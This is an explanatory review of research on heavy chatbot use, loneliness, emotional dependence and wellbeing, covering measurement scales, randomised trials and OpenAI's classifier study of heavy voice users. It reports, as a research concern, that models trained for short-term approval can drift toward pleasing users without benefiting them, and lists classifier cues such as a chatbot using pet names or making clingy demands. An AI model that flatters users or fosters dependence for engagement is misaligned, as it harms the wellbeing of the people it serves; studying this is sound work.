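# Heavy chatbot use, user satisfaction and wellbeing: what studies of loneliness and emotional dependence show

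## How the studies measure enjoyment, dependence and wellbeing

Chatbots that run on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, hold open-ended conversations on almost any subject, and people use them for company as well as for work. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* and found that 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most had used a general-purpose chatbot, and few had used a companion chatbot such as Replika or Character.AI, which offers an ongoing personal relationship. Since 2024, psychologists and computer scientists have followed chatbot users for weeks or months, recording how much they use the chatbots, how much they enjoy them, and how lonely, dependent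 or well they are afterwards.

Much of this research bears on whether a person can enjoy a chatbot, rate it highly and keep returning to it while their wellbeing stays flat or falls. As Kirk and colleagues point out, companies typically train models to win people's approval in brief, separate conversations. Customers then use those models for months. If what pleases people for ten minutes doesn't also do them good over a year, this training will push models towards behaviour that users like but don't benefit from.

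Four studies show the range of methods. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT daily for four weeks. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined that trial with surveys and conversation data from ordinary ChatGPT users. Kirk and colleagues ran another four-week trial with five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to relationship-seeking, or acting like a friend. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. These researchers often use the same words for different things, so the details of the questionnaires matter.

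### Loneliness, contact, dependence and wellbeing

| What it measures | Questionnaire | Sample item | Answers | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, eight items (ULS-8) | "I lack companionship" | 1 (never) to 4 (often) | Fang and colleagues; Kirk and colleagues |
| Socialisation | Lubben Social Network Scale, six items (LSNS-6) | Number of friends one could call on for help | 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more) | Fang and colleagues; Kirk and colleagues |
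| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9), "craving" items only | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | Fang and colleagues |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) | "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success" | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | Fang and colleagues |
| Wellbeing | Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, six items | "I am satisfied with my life" | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | Zhang and colleagues |

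For each of these questionnaires, the researchers reverse the scores on items worded in the opposite direction, then average each person's answers into one score. For example, agreeing with "I am an outgoing person" lowers a loneliness score.

Loneliness is the feeling of having less or poorer company than one wants, which is not the same as being alone. The ULS-8 measures it indirectly, with eight items about experiences such as being left out or having no one to turn to, none of which contains the word "lonely". Zhang and colleagues instead had people rate the statement "I feel lonely". A single item like this is quick but noisier, because one careless answer determines the whole score.

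Socialisation is how much contact with, and support from, family and friends a person has. The LSNS-6 measures it by counting people rather than hours, and includes friends known only online. Someone who eats with the same two friends every evening scores lower than someone who exchanges a message a week with nine. If the first person gives up half of those dinners to talk to a chatbot, their score may not change. Zhang and colleagues used a measure that would show the change. They recorded how much time per day people spent with others in person, in six bands from under ten minutes to over three hours.

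Psychologists designed the ADS-9 to measure dependence on other people, and Fang and colleagues rewrote five of its items to refer to a chatbot. The items are strongly worded; one describes "an unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot becomes distant. After a week of use the average answer was 1.45 out of 5, so most participants were near the bottom of the scale, and a small rise in the average could mean that many people shifted slightly or that a few shifted a lot. Kirk and colleagues used a much milder item. Each week their participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Both measures concern distress at separation, but a rise in one is not comparable with a rise in the other.

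The PCUS covers compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life, such as losing sleep, neglecting tasks or lying to family about the amount of use. Two of its eleven items are about spending progressively more time on the chatbot and devoting too much time to it. Heavy users will therefore tend to score higher on problematic use partly by definition, even if their use hasn't disrupted their lives.

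Measures of wellbeing vary most from study to study. Kirk and colleagues used the WHO-5, a five-item World Health Organization questionnaire on general wellbeing, and the PHQ-GAD-4, four items on depression and anxiety, together with the loneliness and socialisation scales. They then used factor analysis, which finds answers that rise and fall together, to reduce the 23 items to two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Zhang and colleagues averaged six items, which cover life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from others. Because loneliness is part of this score, a person who became lonelier and changed in no other way would show a fall in wellbeing.

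Phang and colleagues used a different definition of emotional wellbeing, made up of loneliness, socialisation, emotional dependence and problematic use. It leaves out depression and life satisfaction, and two of the four measures are about the chatbot. A participant who grew attached to ChatGPT but was otherwise thriving would count as having got worse. The choice is defensible, but it affects what "worse wellbeing" means in summaries of the ChatGPT trial.

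### Ratings, mood and the choice to return

Satisfaction here means satisfaction with the chatbot rather than with life. Kirk and colleagues measured it after every conversation with three sliders, which ran from "dislike" to "like", from "boring" to "engaging" and from "unhelpful" to "helpful". Separate sliders are useful because a chatbot can be engaging but unhelpful. Fang and colleagues recorded overall satisfaction on a ten-point scale and conversation quality on a five-point scale. In their survey of ordinary ChatGPT users, Phang and colleagues asked whether people agreed or disagreed with the statement "I enjoy having casual conversations with ChatGPT".

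Momentary mood is how good or bad a person feels just before or after a conversation. Kirk and colleagues measured it with an affect grid, on which people mark how pleasant and how energised they feel. The difference between the marks before and after a conversation is the lift in mood from that conversation. This lift can be real but gone by the end of the day, so twenty small lifts in a month do not add up to a gain in wellbeing, and researchers have to measure wellbeing separately at the end.

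Outside a trial, the choice to return seems the most reliable measure because it records what people do rather than what they say. Trial participants are paid to return. Fang and colleagues paid $100 for completing the study, and Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses. What participants did beyond the requirement is therefore more informative. Fang and colleagues could look at minutes beyond the daily five. Kirk and colleagues told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them leave at once or stay to say goodbye to the AI. The wage was fixed, so those who stayed gave up time for no extra pay. The evidence from outside a trial is simpler. Of the 439 people whom Zhang and colleagues reached a second time, 108 had stopped using chatbots.

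People who freely choose to return to a chatbot may do so because they enjoy it, need it, find it useful or are in the habit of using it. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again, and a return visit is direct evidence only of wanting.

### What counts as heavy use

Heavy use means use far above the average of the group studied, and the groups differ widely. Participants in the ChatGPT trial were instructed to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. They averaged 5.32 minutes, with individual averages ranging from 1.01 to 27.65. Fang and colleagues treated time as a continuous variable with no cut-off for heavy use, while Phang and colleagues divided the same participants into tenths by total time over the 28 days and paid particular attention to the top tenth.

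Among ChatGPT's ordinary users, Phang and colleagues defined "power users" as people who, on at least one day, were among the top 1,000 by number of messages in Advanced Voice Mode, the feature for talking with ChatGPT aloud in real time. Anyone who qualified once stayed in the group for the rest of the study, so it could include people who used the feature unusually heavily on only one day. The group was a very small share of ChatGPT's users, who numbered over 400 million a week at the time.

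Zhang and colleagues measured intensity with seven items, only one of which is about time. Others cover daily routine, pride in using chatbots, and whether the person would be sorry if chatbots disappeared. A high score therefore mixes heavy use with attachment. On the time item, the average answer at the start fell between "10-30 minutes" and "31-60 minutes" a day, and the top band was more than three hours. The heaviest user in the ChatGPT trial would have ticked the second-lowest band. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, everyone talked for five to ten minutes each weekday, so none were heavy users in this sense. The "dose" they varied was how relationship-seeking the model's behaviour was.

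The minutes of use are partly estimated, because a log of typed messages does not record how long someone sat reading. Phang and colleagues counted the gap between two messages if it was under a minute, and otherwise allowed 15 seconds for the message. When they checked this rule against voice recordings of known length, it tended to underestimate the time. The estimates are acceptable for ranking people from light to heavy users, but less suitable for advice about how many minutes are safe. A reassuring result among people who talk for five minutes a day is also weak evidence about those who talk for three hours.

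### What each design can show

A one-time survey records use and wellbeing at the same moment, so if it finds that heavy users are lonelier, it cannot show why. People who are already lonely or unwell may choose to use chatbots more (selection), or time with the chatbot may replace time with other people and make users lonelier (displacement). Something else, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, may also cause both the loneliness and the heavy use. If people choose whether to answer the survey, those who do may not be typical users. Phang and colleagues got 4,076 responses from a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, and people who respond to a pop-up may feel differently about ChatGPT from those who ignore it.

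A panel study, which surveys the same people several times without controlling their chatbot use, gives stronger evidence. Researchers can compare people who started with the same wellbeing and see whether the heavier users ended up worse off. This accounts for differences in wellbeing at the start, but not for changes between surveys. The study by Zhang and colleagues ran two surveys a year apart. If a person's wellbeing dropped in March and their chatbot use rose in June, the data would look the same as if the chatbot use had risen first. The study's test of displacement is weaker still, because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside the outcome that time is supposed to explain.

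This panel also lost 62.9% of its participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. The heaviest chatbot users were among the least likely to return. The researchers adjusted statistically for such differences, but could not adjust for differences they had not recorded.

A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so lonely people, recent divorcees and enthusiasts end up in every group in roughly equal numbers. A later difference between groups can then be attributed to the condition. This inference is weaker if many people drop out. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the ChatGPT trial, 981 completed it. Kirk and colleagues retained 91% of those who started, with no difference between conditions. More importantly, randomisation only helps identify the effects of what the researchers assigned, and in the ChatGPT trial they did not assign the amount of use.

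### Minutes and loneliness, a worked example

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three kinds of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation. They found that people who spent more time a day with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the study (regression coefficient 0.034).

A regression coefficient is the difference in the outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in another factor, among people who are alike on the remaining factors in the calculation. Here the remaining factors were starting loneliness, age, gender, and the assigned chatbot and topic, and the unit was one standard deviation of daily use. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical member of a group is from the group's average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.

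So a participant whose daily use was one standard deviation higher than another's ended up about 0.034 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4. Is that a lot? At the start the average was 2.22 and the standard deviation 0.77, so the difference is about 4% of a standard deviation. Put another way, someone who changes one of their eight answers by one step, say from "rarely" to "sometimes", moves their score by 0.125. The difference that goes with heavier use is about a quarter of that. It is statistically significant, which means that chance alone would rarely produce it, and it is also very small. (An average this small could still hide a large change in a few people.)

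The trial cannot show whether the extra minutes caused the extra loneliness, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot, with a minimum of five minutes a day and no maximum. Its analysis of usage time is therefore that of a panel study, even though the trial was randomised in other respects.

The data show faint signs of selection. Phang and colleagues report that people who began with less socialisation used ChatGPT more, with a correlation of −0.09 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship). This form of selection cannot explain why heavy users' socialisation fell. If anything, it worked against that result, because people who started low tended to rise over the month, as extreme scores usually do when measured again. Events after the start of the study are a more serious worry. If a participant's partner leaves in the second week, the participant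 might talk to ChatGPT for longer and be lonelier by the fourth week. The regression would attribute the loneliness to the extra minutes, and adjusting for the participant's initial loneliness would not help, because it was measured before the partner left.

The trial's random assignment cannot isolate the effect of time spent with the chatbot, although it did change daily use a little. People with the text chatbot averaged 4.35 minutes a day, those with the neutral voice 5.56 and those with the engaging voice 6.16. But a voice also changes what people talk about and how the replies sound, so a difference between these groups cannot be attributed to minutes alone. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused the average change in loneliness over the month.

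To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to randomise the amount. They could assign some people ten minutes a day and others an hour, or ask a randomly chosen half of a group of existing heavy users to cut down. None of these four studies did this. Kirk and colleagues came closest, because besides the month-long trial they ran another in which 1,506 people talked to the AI in a single session. But they did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so they treat comparisons between them as non-causal.

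### Three claims that need different evidence

The worry that people enjoy using chatbots even though it harms them combines three claims, which differ in strength and in the data needed to test them.

The mildest claim is that people enjoy a chatbot but get no lasting benefit from it. Testing this requires satisfaction ratings, wellbeing scores from before and after a period of weeks, and a comparison group that spent the time on something else, since wellbeing changes with the seasons anyway. It also requires many participants, because a small trial that finds no benefit may be too imprecise to detect one. Only a narrow margin of error around zero supports the conclusion that there was little or no benefit.

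A stronger claim is that enjoyment and worsening wellbeing occur together in the same people. Testing this requires both measures from each person, because group averages can be misleading. Suppose 70 of 100 users love the chatbot and their wellbeing stays the same, while the other 30 dislike it and get worse. On average the group enjoys the chatbot and its wellbeing falls, but nobody who enjoys it has got worse. Researchers therefore need to report how many satisfied users declined, and whether that share is higher than among people who were less satisfied or had no chatbot, because some people get worse in any month. Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues collected ratings and wellbeing-related scores from the same participants, so their data could in principle answer this. Zhang and colleagues tracked individuals' wellbeing for longer but did not ask them to rate the chatbot. Their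 closest measure is the item about being sorry if chatbots disappeared.

The strongest claim, that enjoyable chatbot use causes wellbeing to decline, does not follow from finding the two together. A man whose health is failing may find a chatbot the best part of his day, and he will report high satisfaction and falling wellbeing even though the chatbot only helps him. Testing the claim requires randomly assigning people to different amounts of use, or to a chatbot or no chatbot, and measuring both enjoyment and wellbeing. If researchers suspect that chatbot use lowers wellbeing by displacing time with other people, they also need to measure that time after the extra use began and before wellbeing changed.

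## Trials that compare a chatbot with another activity

Whether using a chatbot is good for people depends partly on what they would have done instead. Talking to ChatGPT may be better than spending the evening brooding but worse than spending it with friends. Researchers running a trial therefore have to choose a comparison, and they have tried silence, YouTube videos, word games, writing in a diary, talking to a stranger and using a blander chatbot.

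### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, paid people recruited online to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some talked to a chatbot called Jessie, which ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Others talked to Jessie believing it was a person, talked to another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. Participants rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a 100-point scale, both before and after the 15 minutes. The effect size d in the table is the fall in loneliness measured in standard deviations, so a negative figure means people became lonelier.

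| How people spent 15 minutes | Number of people | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

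Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among people who knew they were talking to a chatbot. People who did nothing became lonelier, so the chatbot's advantage over doing nothing was nearly 12 points. Its advantage over watching YouTube was less than 4 points, and it had no advantage over talking to another person. The YouTube result is the least certain, because the group was small and its fall in loneliness narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger group might have shown that videos help too.

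The comparison with a person is also limited, because the person was a stranger doing the same paid task, not a friend. If no partner turned up within a minute, the participant got the disguised chatbot instead, and the researchers left out the 63% who saw through the disguise, so chance alone no longer determined who was in the person and disguised-chatbot groups. Hopeful expectations can't easily explain the relief, though, because participants ended up less lonely than they had predicted they would be after talking to the chatbot.

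De Freitas and colleagues attribute the relief mainly to "feeling heard", the sense that someone understands your thoughts and feelings and receives them with attention, empathy and respect. To test this, they gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. One, called Jessie, was caring and friendly, another was a general assistant that stuck to the task and showed no emotion, and the third could help only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 points with the assistant, but did not fall with the limited chatbot. People's ratings of how heard they felt averaged 71, 25 and 12 out of 100, respectively.

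In the researchers' statistical model, feeling heard accounted for more of the relief from loneliness than how competent the chatbot seemed. This evidence is weaker than the rest because people rated both after the conversation, and someone who already felt less lonely may have rated the chatbot more highly. The comparison between the chatbots doesn't depend on these ratings. The researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random, so the warmer style did relieve loneliness more than the neutral one.

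Comparing a chatbot with journaling is a harder test than comparing it with doing nothing, since writing about one's feelings has some benefits of its own. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison. In the study, 334 people had three conversations of about five minutes each with GPT-4 on assigned topics, while 193 others wrote for about a minute on each of twelve topics. After each topic, everyone rated their happiness at that moment from 0 to 100. People were happier after chatting than after writing on nine of the twelve topics. The chatbot's advantage grew by 1.4 points with each step down a ranking of the topics from the happiest to write about (gratitude) to the unhappiest (hurt feelings).

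The chatbot's tone seems to explain the result. It was more upbeat than the user in 90% of cases, and people who began by describing something painful gradually took on its tone. Heffner and colleagues point out that the upbeat tone may distract people from working through a problem and may come from training chatbots on human feedback.

The paper describes no random assignment, and the two groups differed noticeably in age and sex. The chatbot users averaged 45 years old and 43% were women, while the diary writers averaged 37 and 62% were women. Reassuringly, the first thing people wrote on each topic was similar in length and tone in both groups. But the diary writers had to write about all twelve topics, including the sad ones, while each chatbot user discussed only three.

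### A week of daily conversations

De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk for 15 minutes a day for a week to a version of Jessie that remembered earlier conversations. A control group only reported its loneliness once a day. In the chatbot group, 314 people completed all seven days, as did 362 in the control group. Over the week, chatbot users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it (d = 0.20). It fell after the conversation every day, with the largest drop on the first day.

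The gap between the chatbot users and the control group did not widen over the week, as it should have if each conversation also did some lasting good. People who had just talked to Jessie scored 4.2 points lower on loneliness than the control group on both day 2 and day 5. Loneliness fell in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day among the chatbot users and 1.4 points in the control group. The researchers suggest that a daily question about loneliness may itself feel like a sign of care. Without a control group, the decline among the chatbot users would have looked like an effect of the chatbot.

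The comparison also favors the chatbot because users answered right after a conversation. The abstract of the published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), refers to "momentary reductions" in loneliness, whereas the working paper described a reduction over the course of a week. In a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), the lead researcher accepts that the benefits recur from day to day but don't accumulate.

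### A stranger, a diary and a word game

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) recruited 296 students in their first semester of university, when many people are lonely. For two weeks, each student had one daily task on the messaging app Discord: texting a randomly chosen fellow first-year, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. The researchers built Sam on GPT-4o and designed it to behave like a caring friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in. Both texting groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day, according to Adevărul's *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*, so the amount of texting is unlikely to explain any difference between them.

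The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that over two weeks, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, and by about 2% both among those who used a chatbot named Sam and among those who wrote a sentence a day in a journal. Only the peer group was measurably less lonely at the end. However, students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, an account from the researchers' university, UBC.

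A lack of empathy can't explain this result, because Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li attributes it to people having no chance to give something back to a chatbot. Students were more likely to respond in kind to a person than to Sam, and supporting someone else may help people feel that they matter. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the trial did not vary how much support the students gave.

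De Freitas objects that the students in the peer group had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. He also notes that a fellow student can help someone meet other people, which a chatbot can't. These are good reasons to doubt that texting alone accounts for the difference between the peer and the chatbot. They explain less well why a supportive chatbot did no better than a one-sentence journal. A better memory might have helped, but Jessie had one in De Freitas's own study, and its benefits did not build up over a week either.

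The researchers caution that students have many chances to meet people, and that a chatbot might help isolated older adults more. They also stress that the trial does not show chatbots make people lonelier.

In a somewhat longer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle. Both groups were to do this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and the researchers checked screenshots to confirm that they did. Because the games are also a solitary, word-based daily routine and take the same amount of time, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the conversation. Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a broader measure of belonging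 and relationships.

However, Guingrich and Graziano's trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, and a trial of that size will usually fail to detect a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. De Freitas and colleagues measured a reduction in loneliness of only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations straight after a conversation with Jessie. Guingrich and Graziano's result therefore makes a large effect on loneliness unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The same is true of Li and colleagues' trial, which had about 100 students per group.

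The Replika users' opinions of the chatbot were a poor guide to its effects. Those who saw it as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.71 on the last day), but how humanlike they found it did not correlate with their scores on the social health questionnaire. Replika also did not seem to satisfy the need for company. Its users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players did after one week and after two, although the difference had disappeared by day 21.

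Guingrich and Graziano had predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the word games. Four weeks after the trial, they asked 133 of the participants whether they had carried on without pay. In Li and colleagues' trial, the students who texted a peer were the most likely to keep up the routine, followed by the chatbot users and then the journal writers, although the chatbot and the journal had the same effect on loneliness.

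### Personal advice and a wellbeing app

People also ask chatbots for help with particular problems, and a single conversation about one might have a lasting effect. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this with 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK population. Each participant talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

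Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it. GPT-4o also offered suggestions to the control group in conversations about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. Among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

Discussing a personal problem did not improve participants' wellbeing. Immediately afterwards, those who had done so were slightly worse off than the control group, by 0.09 on a score that combined ten questionnaires. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with a margin of error from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better, so advice is unlikely to have a sizeable advantage over small talk. The averages also don't seem to conceal a badly affected group, since between 6% and 8% of participants in every condition got noticeably worse on short tests of depression or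 anxiety.

People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in wellbeing than people who didn't, but this was also true in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. The advice therefore may not have caused the difference. People who are ready to make changes in their lives may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better.

Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so it can't show how a conversation with GPT-4o compares with no conversation. The four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues has the same limitation. Luettgau and colleagues did find that wellbeing rose for a while after the chat about hobbies but was roughly back at its starting level by the follow-up. It is therefore not very likely that both groups gained a lasting benefit that a comparison between them would miss.

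A trial of the wellbeing app Flourish had a more encouraging result. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), Cachia, Zhao and colleagues report on 486 students at three US colleges, who either received the app for six weeks or went on a waiting list. Students with the app were asked to use it twice a week and averaged 3.5 days a week. By week 6 they reported more positive feelings than the waiting-list group (d = 0.33). Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester but slightly faster among the app users, who also gained in resilience and sense of belonging. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings.

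Most of the gains were small, and the significant ones had p-values between about 0.02 and 0.05. But six of the twelve outcomes were significant, which is more than one would expect by chance. Two authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and another, De Freitas, advises it and holds shares.

Flourish's chatbot, Sunnie, differs from GPT-4o by following a short conversation about the user's mood with a suggested activity, such as complimenting someone, keeping a journal or going for a walk. Cachia and colleagues suspect that encouraging users to interact with other people explains part of the social benefit. Their trial can't confirm this, because the students received the conversations, activities and weekly reports together.

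The control groups differ just as much. Students on a waiting list know they are missing out, and students given a new app know researchers hope it will help them. Either could affect their questionnaire answers. Luettgau and colleagues' control group had a chatbot, the same amount of time and the same attention. To compare the two products fairly, researchers would have to give some students Flourish and others an equally engaging app without the coaching.

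### Adding conversations and taking AI away

Two large trials from 2026 changed how much some people used AI and compared them with people whose habits stayed much the same. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports 12,365 participants.

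People asked to talk to AI ended the month lonelier than the control group, with lower life satisfaction and a more depressed mood. They also ate more dinners alone. Yet Osmonbekov reports that they rated their AI conversations as more pleasant on average than the control group did. Critics of chatbots worry about a similar pattern, in which people enjoy the conversations while their wellbeing declines. Random assignment supports the claim that the daily conversations caused the decline here. But these are group averages, so they don't show whether the people who enjoyed the conversations were the ones who became lonelier.

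The effects may also be small for a typical person. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik calculated that a sample of 8,000 would let them detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in a friend. The plan also set out rival predictions. Daily conversations might help people sort out their feelings or keep their attention on their problems. AI might support people's relationships or replace some of the time they spend on them, perhaps by taking their side in quarrels. The results fit the more pessimistic prediction in each case.

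It is less certain that the AI was responsible. The control group had no daily task, so the trial can't separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from the effect of dwelling on personal matters every day. People who spent the month writing about their worries might have become gloomier too. Being told to confide in a chatbot may also have reminded some people that they had nobody else to confide in. Most participants had not sought out these conversations, so their experience may differ from that of people who do.

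In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up all AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The one-day group is a good control because everyone in both groups had agreed to a break. After two weeks, the 14-day group was less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), had met more people in person and had spent more time socialising.

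Few of these people were using ChatGPT for company, and 84.4% said they used it most often for productivity. Participants explained that during the two-week break they had asked other people for help with things they would normally have given to AI. Someone who usually asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet, for example, might ask a colleague instead. Chatbot use may therefore displace contact with people even when users have no emotional bond or personal conversations with the chatbot.

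The evidence for this is modest. The effect on loneliness is small, and everyone knew which group they were in, so people on the long break may have expected to become more sociable and made an effort to do so. Two weeks after they went back to using AI, the difference in loneliness had grown slightly instead of fading (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). The renewed contacts may have lasted, but with p-values like these, the increase could also be chance. Because the trial compared a break with ordinary use, it can't show whether the heaviest users would benefit most from cutting down.

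### Why the relief doesn't add up

The results of the short and long trials seem to differ partly because the trials measure different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt right then. Questionnaires such as the UCLA scale measure how often people lack companionship or feel left out. A pleasant chat may make someone feel less lonely without changing their answers to such a questionnaire, because they still have the same people to call on.

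After two weeks, the students in Li and colleagues' trial who texted a fellow student knew someone new at their university. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago who studies social connection, commented on the French trial for Osmonbekov's article. He argued that talking to a chatbot creates no meaningful connection because it lacks the sense of being known by another person. People did tell De Freitas and colleagues that they felt heard by Jessie. Their reports are compatible with Epley's view if feeling heard can relieve loneliness for a while, but lasting relief takes someone who remembers you and might need you in return.

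Brief relief from a daily conversation would also do little to reduce loneliness over time. If each conversation lowers loneliness by 6 points on De Freitas's 100-point scale for an hour, the average reduction over 16 waking hours is less than 0.4 points, or about 1% of a standard deviation. Even the French trial was too small to detect a difference of that size. Any loss of human contact could easily outweigh it, and Fréget and colleagues found that people who talked to AI every day ate more of their dinners alone.

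## How ChatGPT's heaviest voice users talk to it

Most people in these trials talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to, and few did so for long each day. People who choose to talk to one far more may use it differently, so Phang and colleagues ran a second study alongside the four-week trial, looking at what ordinary ChatGPT users did over about three months from late 2024. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before.

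The study concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode because the researchers expected live speech to bring out more emotion than typing. In a first count of 398,707 conversations, most signs of emotion turned up three to ten times as often in spoken conversations as in typed ones. Speech itself may not be the cause, because in the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, voice users did not clearly show more emotion than people who typed. People who want an emotional conversation with ChatGPT probably prefer to have it aloud.

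### Twenty-five questions about a conversation

To protect users' privacy, the researchers used a language model to classify the conversations, and nobody at OpenAI read them. They wrote 25 classifiers, which are questions about a conversation that the model answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The questions concern emotional cues, meaning moments when feelings matter to the exchange.

The classifiers work in two tiers. Five broad ones cover the conversation as a whole and look for loneliness, vulnerability, self-doubt, problematic use and dependence on ChatGPT. The other 20 look for something specific. Twelve of them are about the user's messages, six are about ChatGPT's, and two are about an exchange between them. These are some examples:

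| Classifier | Whose words | What the language model looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking support | User's | A request for emotional support or comfort |
| Prefer chatbot | User's | A preference for discussing feelings with the chatbot rather than people |
| Distress from unavailability | User's | Frustration or anxiety when the chatbot is down or slow |
| Pet name | ChatGPT's | A name for the user such as "honey" or "sweetie" |
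| Demands | ChatGPT's | Needy or clingy demands on the user |
| Relationship title | Both | Asking for or accepting a title such as "girlfriend" or "husband" |

Each specific question belongs to one or more of the broad ones, and the language model answers it only if it answered "yes" to at least one of those. Otherwise the program records a "no" without checking. Suppose a user describes a miserable week and ChatGPT replies, "Oh honey, that sounds hard." If the model answers "yes" to a broad question that covers pet names, it then checks for a pet name and finds one. If the user had cheerfully asked for a pancake recipe and ChatGPT had called them "honey", the model might have answered "no" to all the broad questions, and the pet name would have gone uncounted. Using two tiers saves a lot of computing, because most conversations contain little emotion, but it can miss cues in light-hearted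 ones.

Long conversations cause the opposite error. In the basic version of the method, the model classifies each message separately, and one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation. If the model wrongly flags one message in a hundred, it will wrongly flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Heavy users could then look more emotional just because they talk for longer.

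Phang and colleagues worked out a correction. Instead of giving a flagged conversation a score of 1, they calculate how likely it is that a random sample of its messages would include a flagged one. For a conversation with N messages, of which m are flagged, and a sample of K messages, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

With a sample of ten, one flagged message in a hundred gives a score of 0.1. When the researchers applied this correction to the trial conversations, the heaviest users' scores fell relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern stayed much the same.

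They did not test it on ordinary users' conversations. The model classified each of those conversations as a whole, so there were no separate messages to sample. This means false alarms can't accumulate across messages, but a long transcript still contains more text that the model could misclassify.

The researchers also checked each classifier against only a small set of example conversations, and they treat the results as a rough description of how people talk, not a precise reading of any one conversation. The model was given transcripts rather than audio, so it couldn't detect from someone's voice whether they were laughing or close to tears.

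### Heavy users and typical users

The researchers compared the power users, who had each ranked among the day's top 1,000 voice users at least once, with a control group of randomly chosen users of Advanced Voice Mode. The comparison therefore leaves out people who only type.

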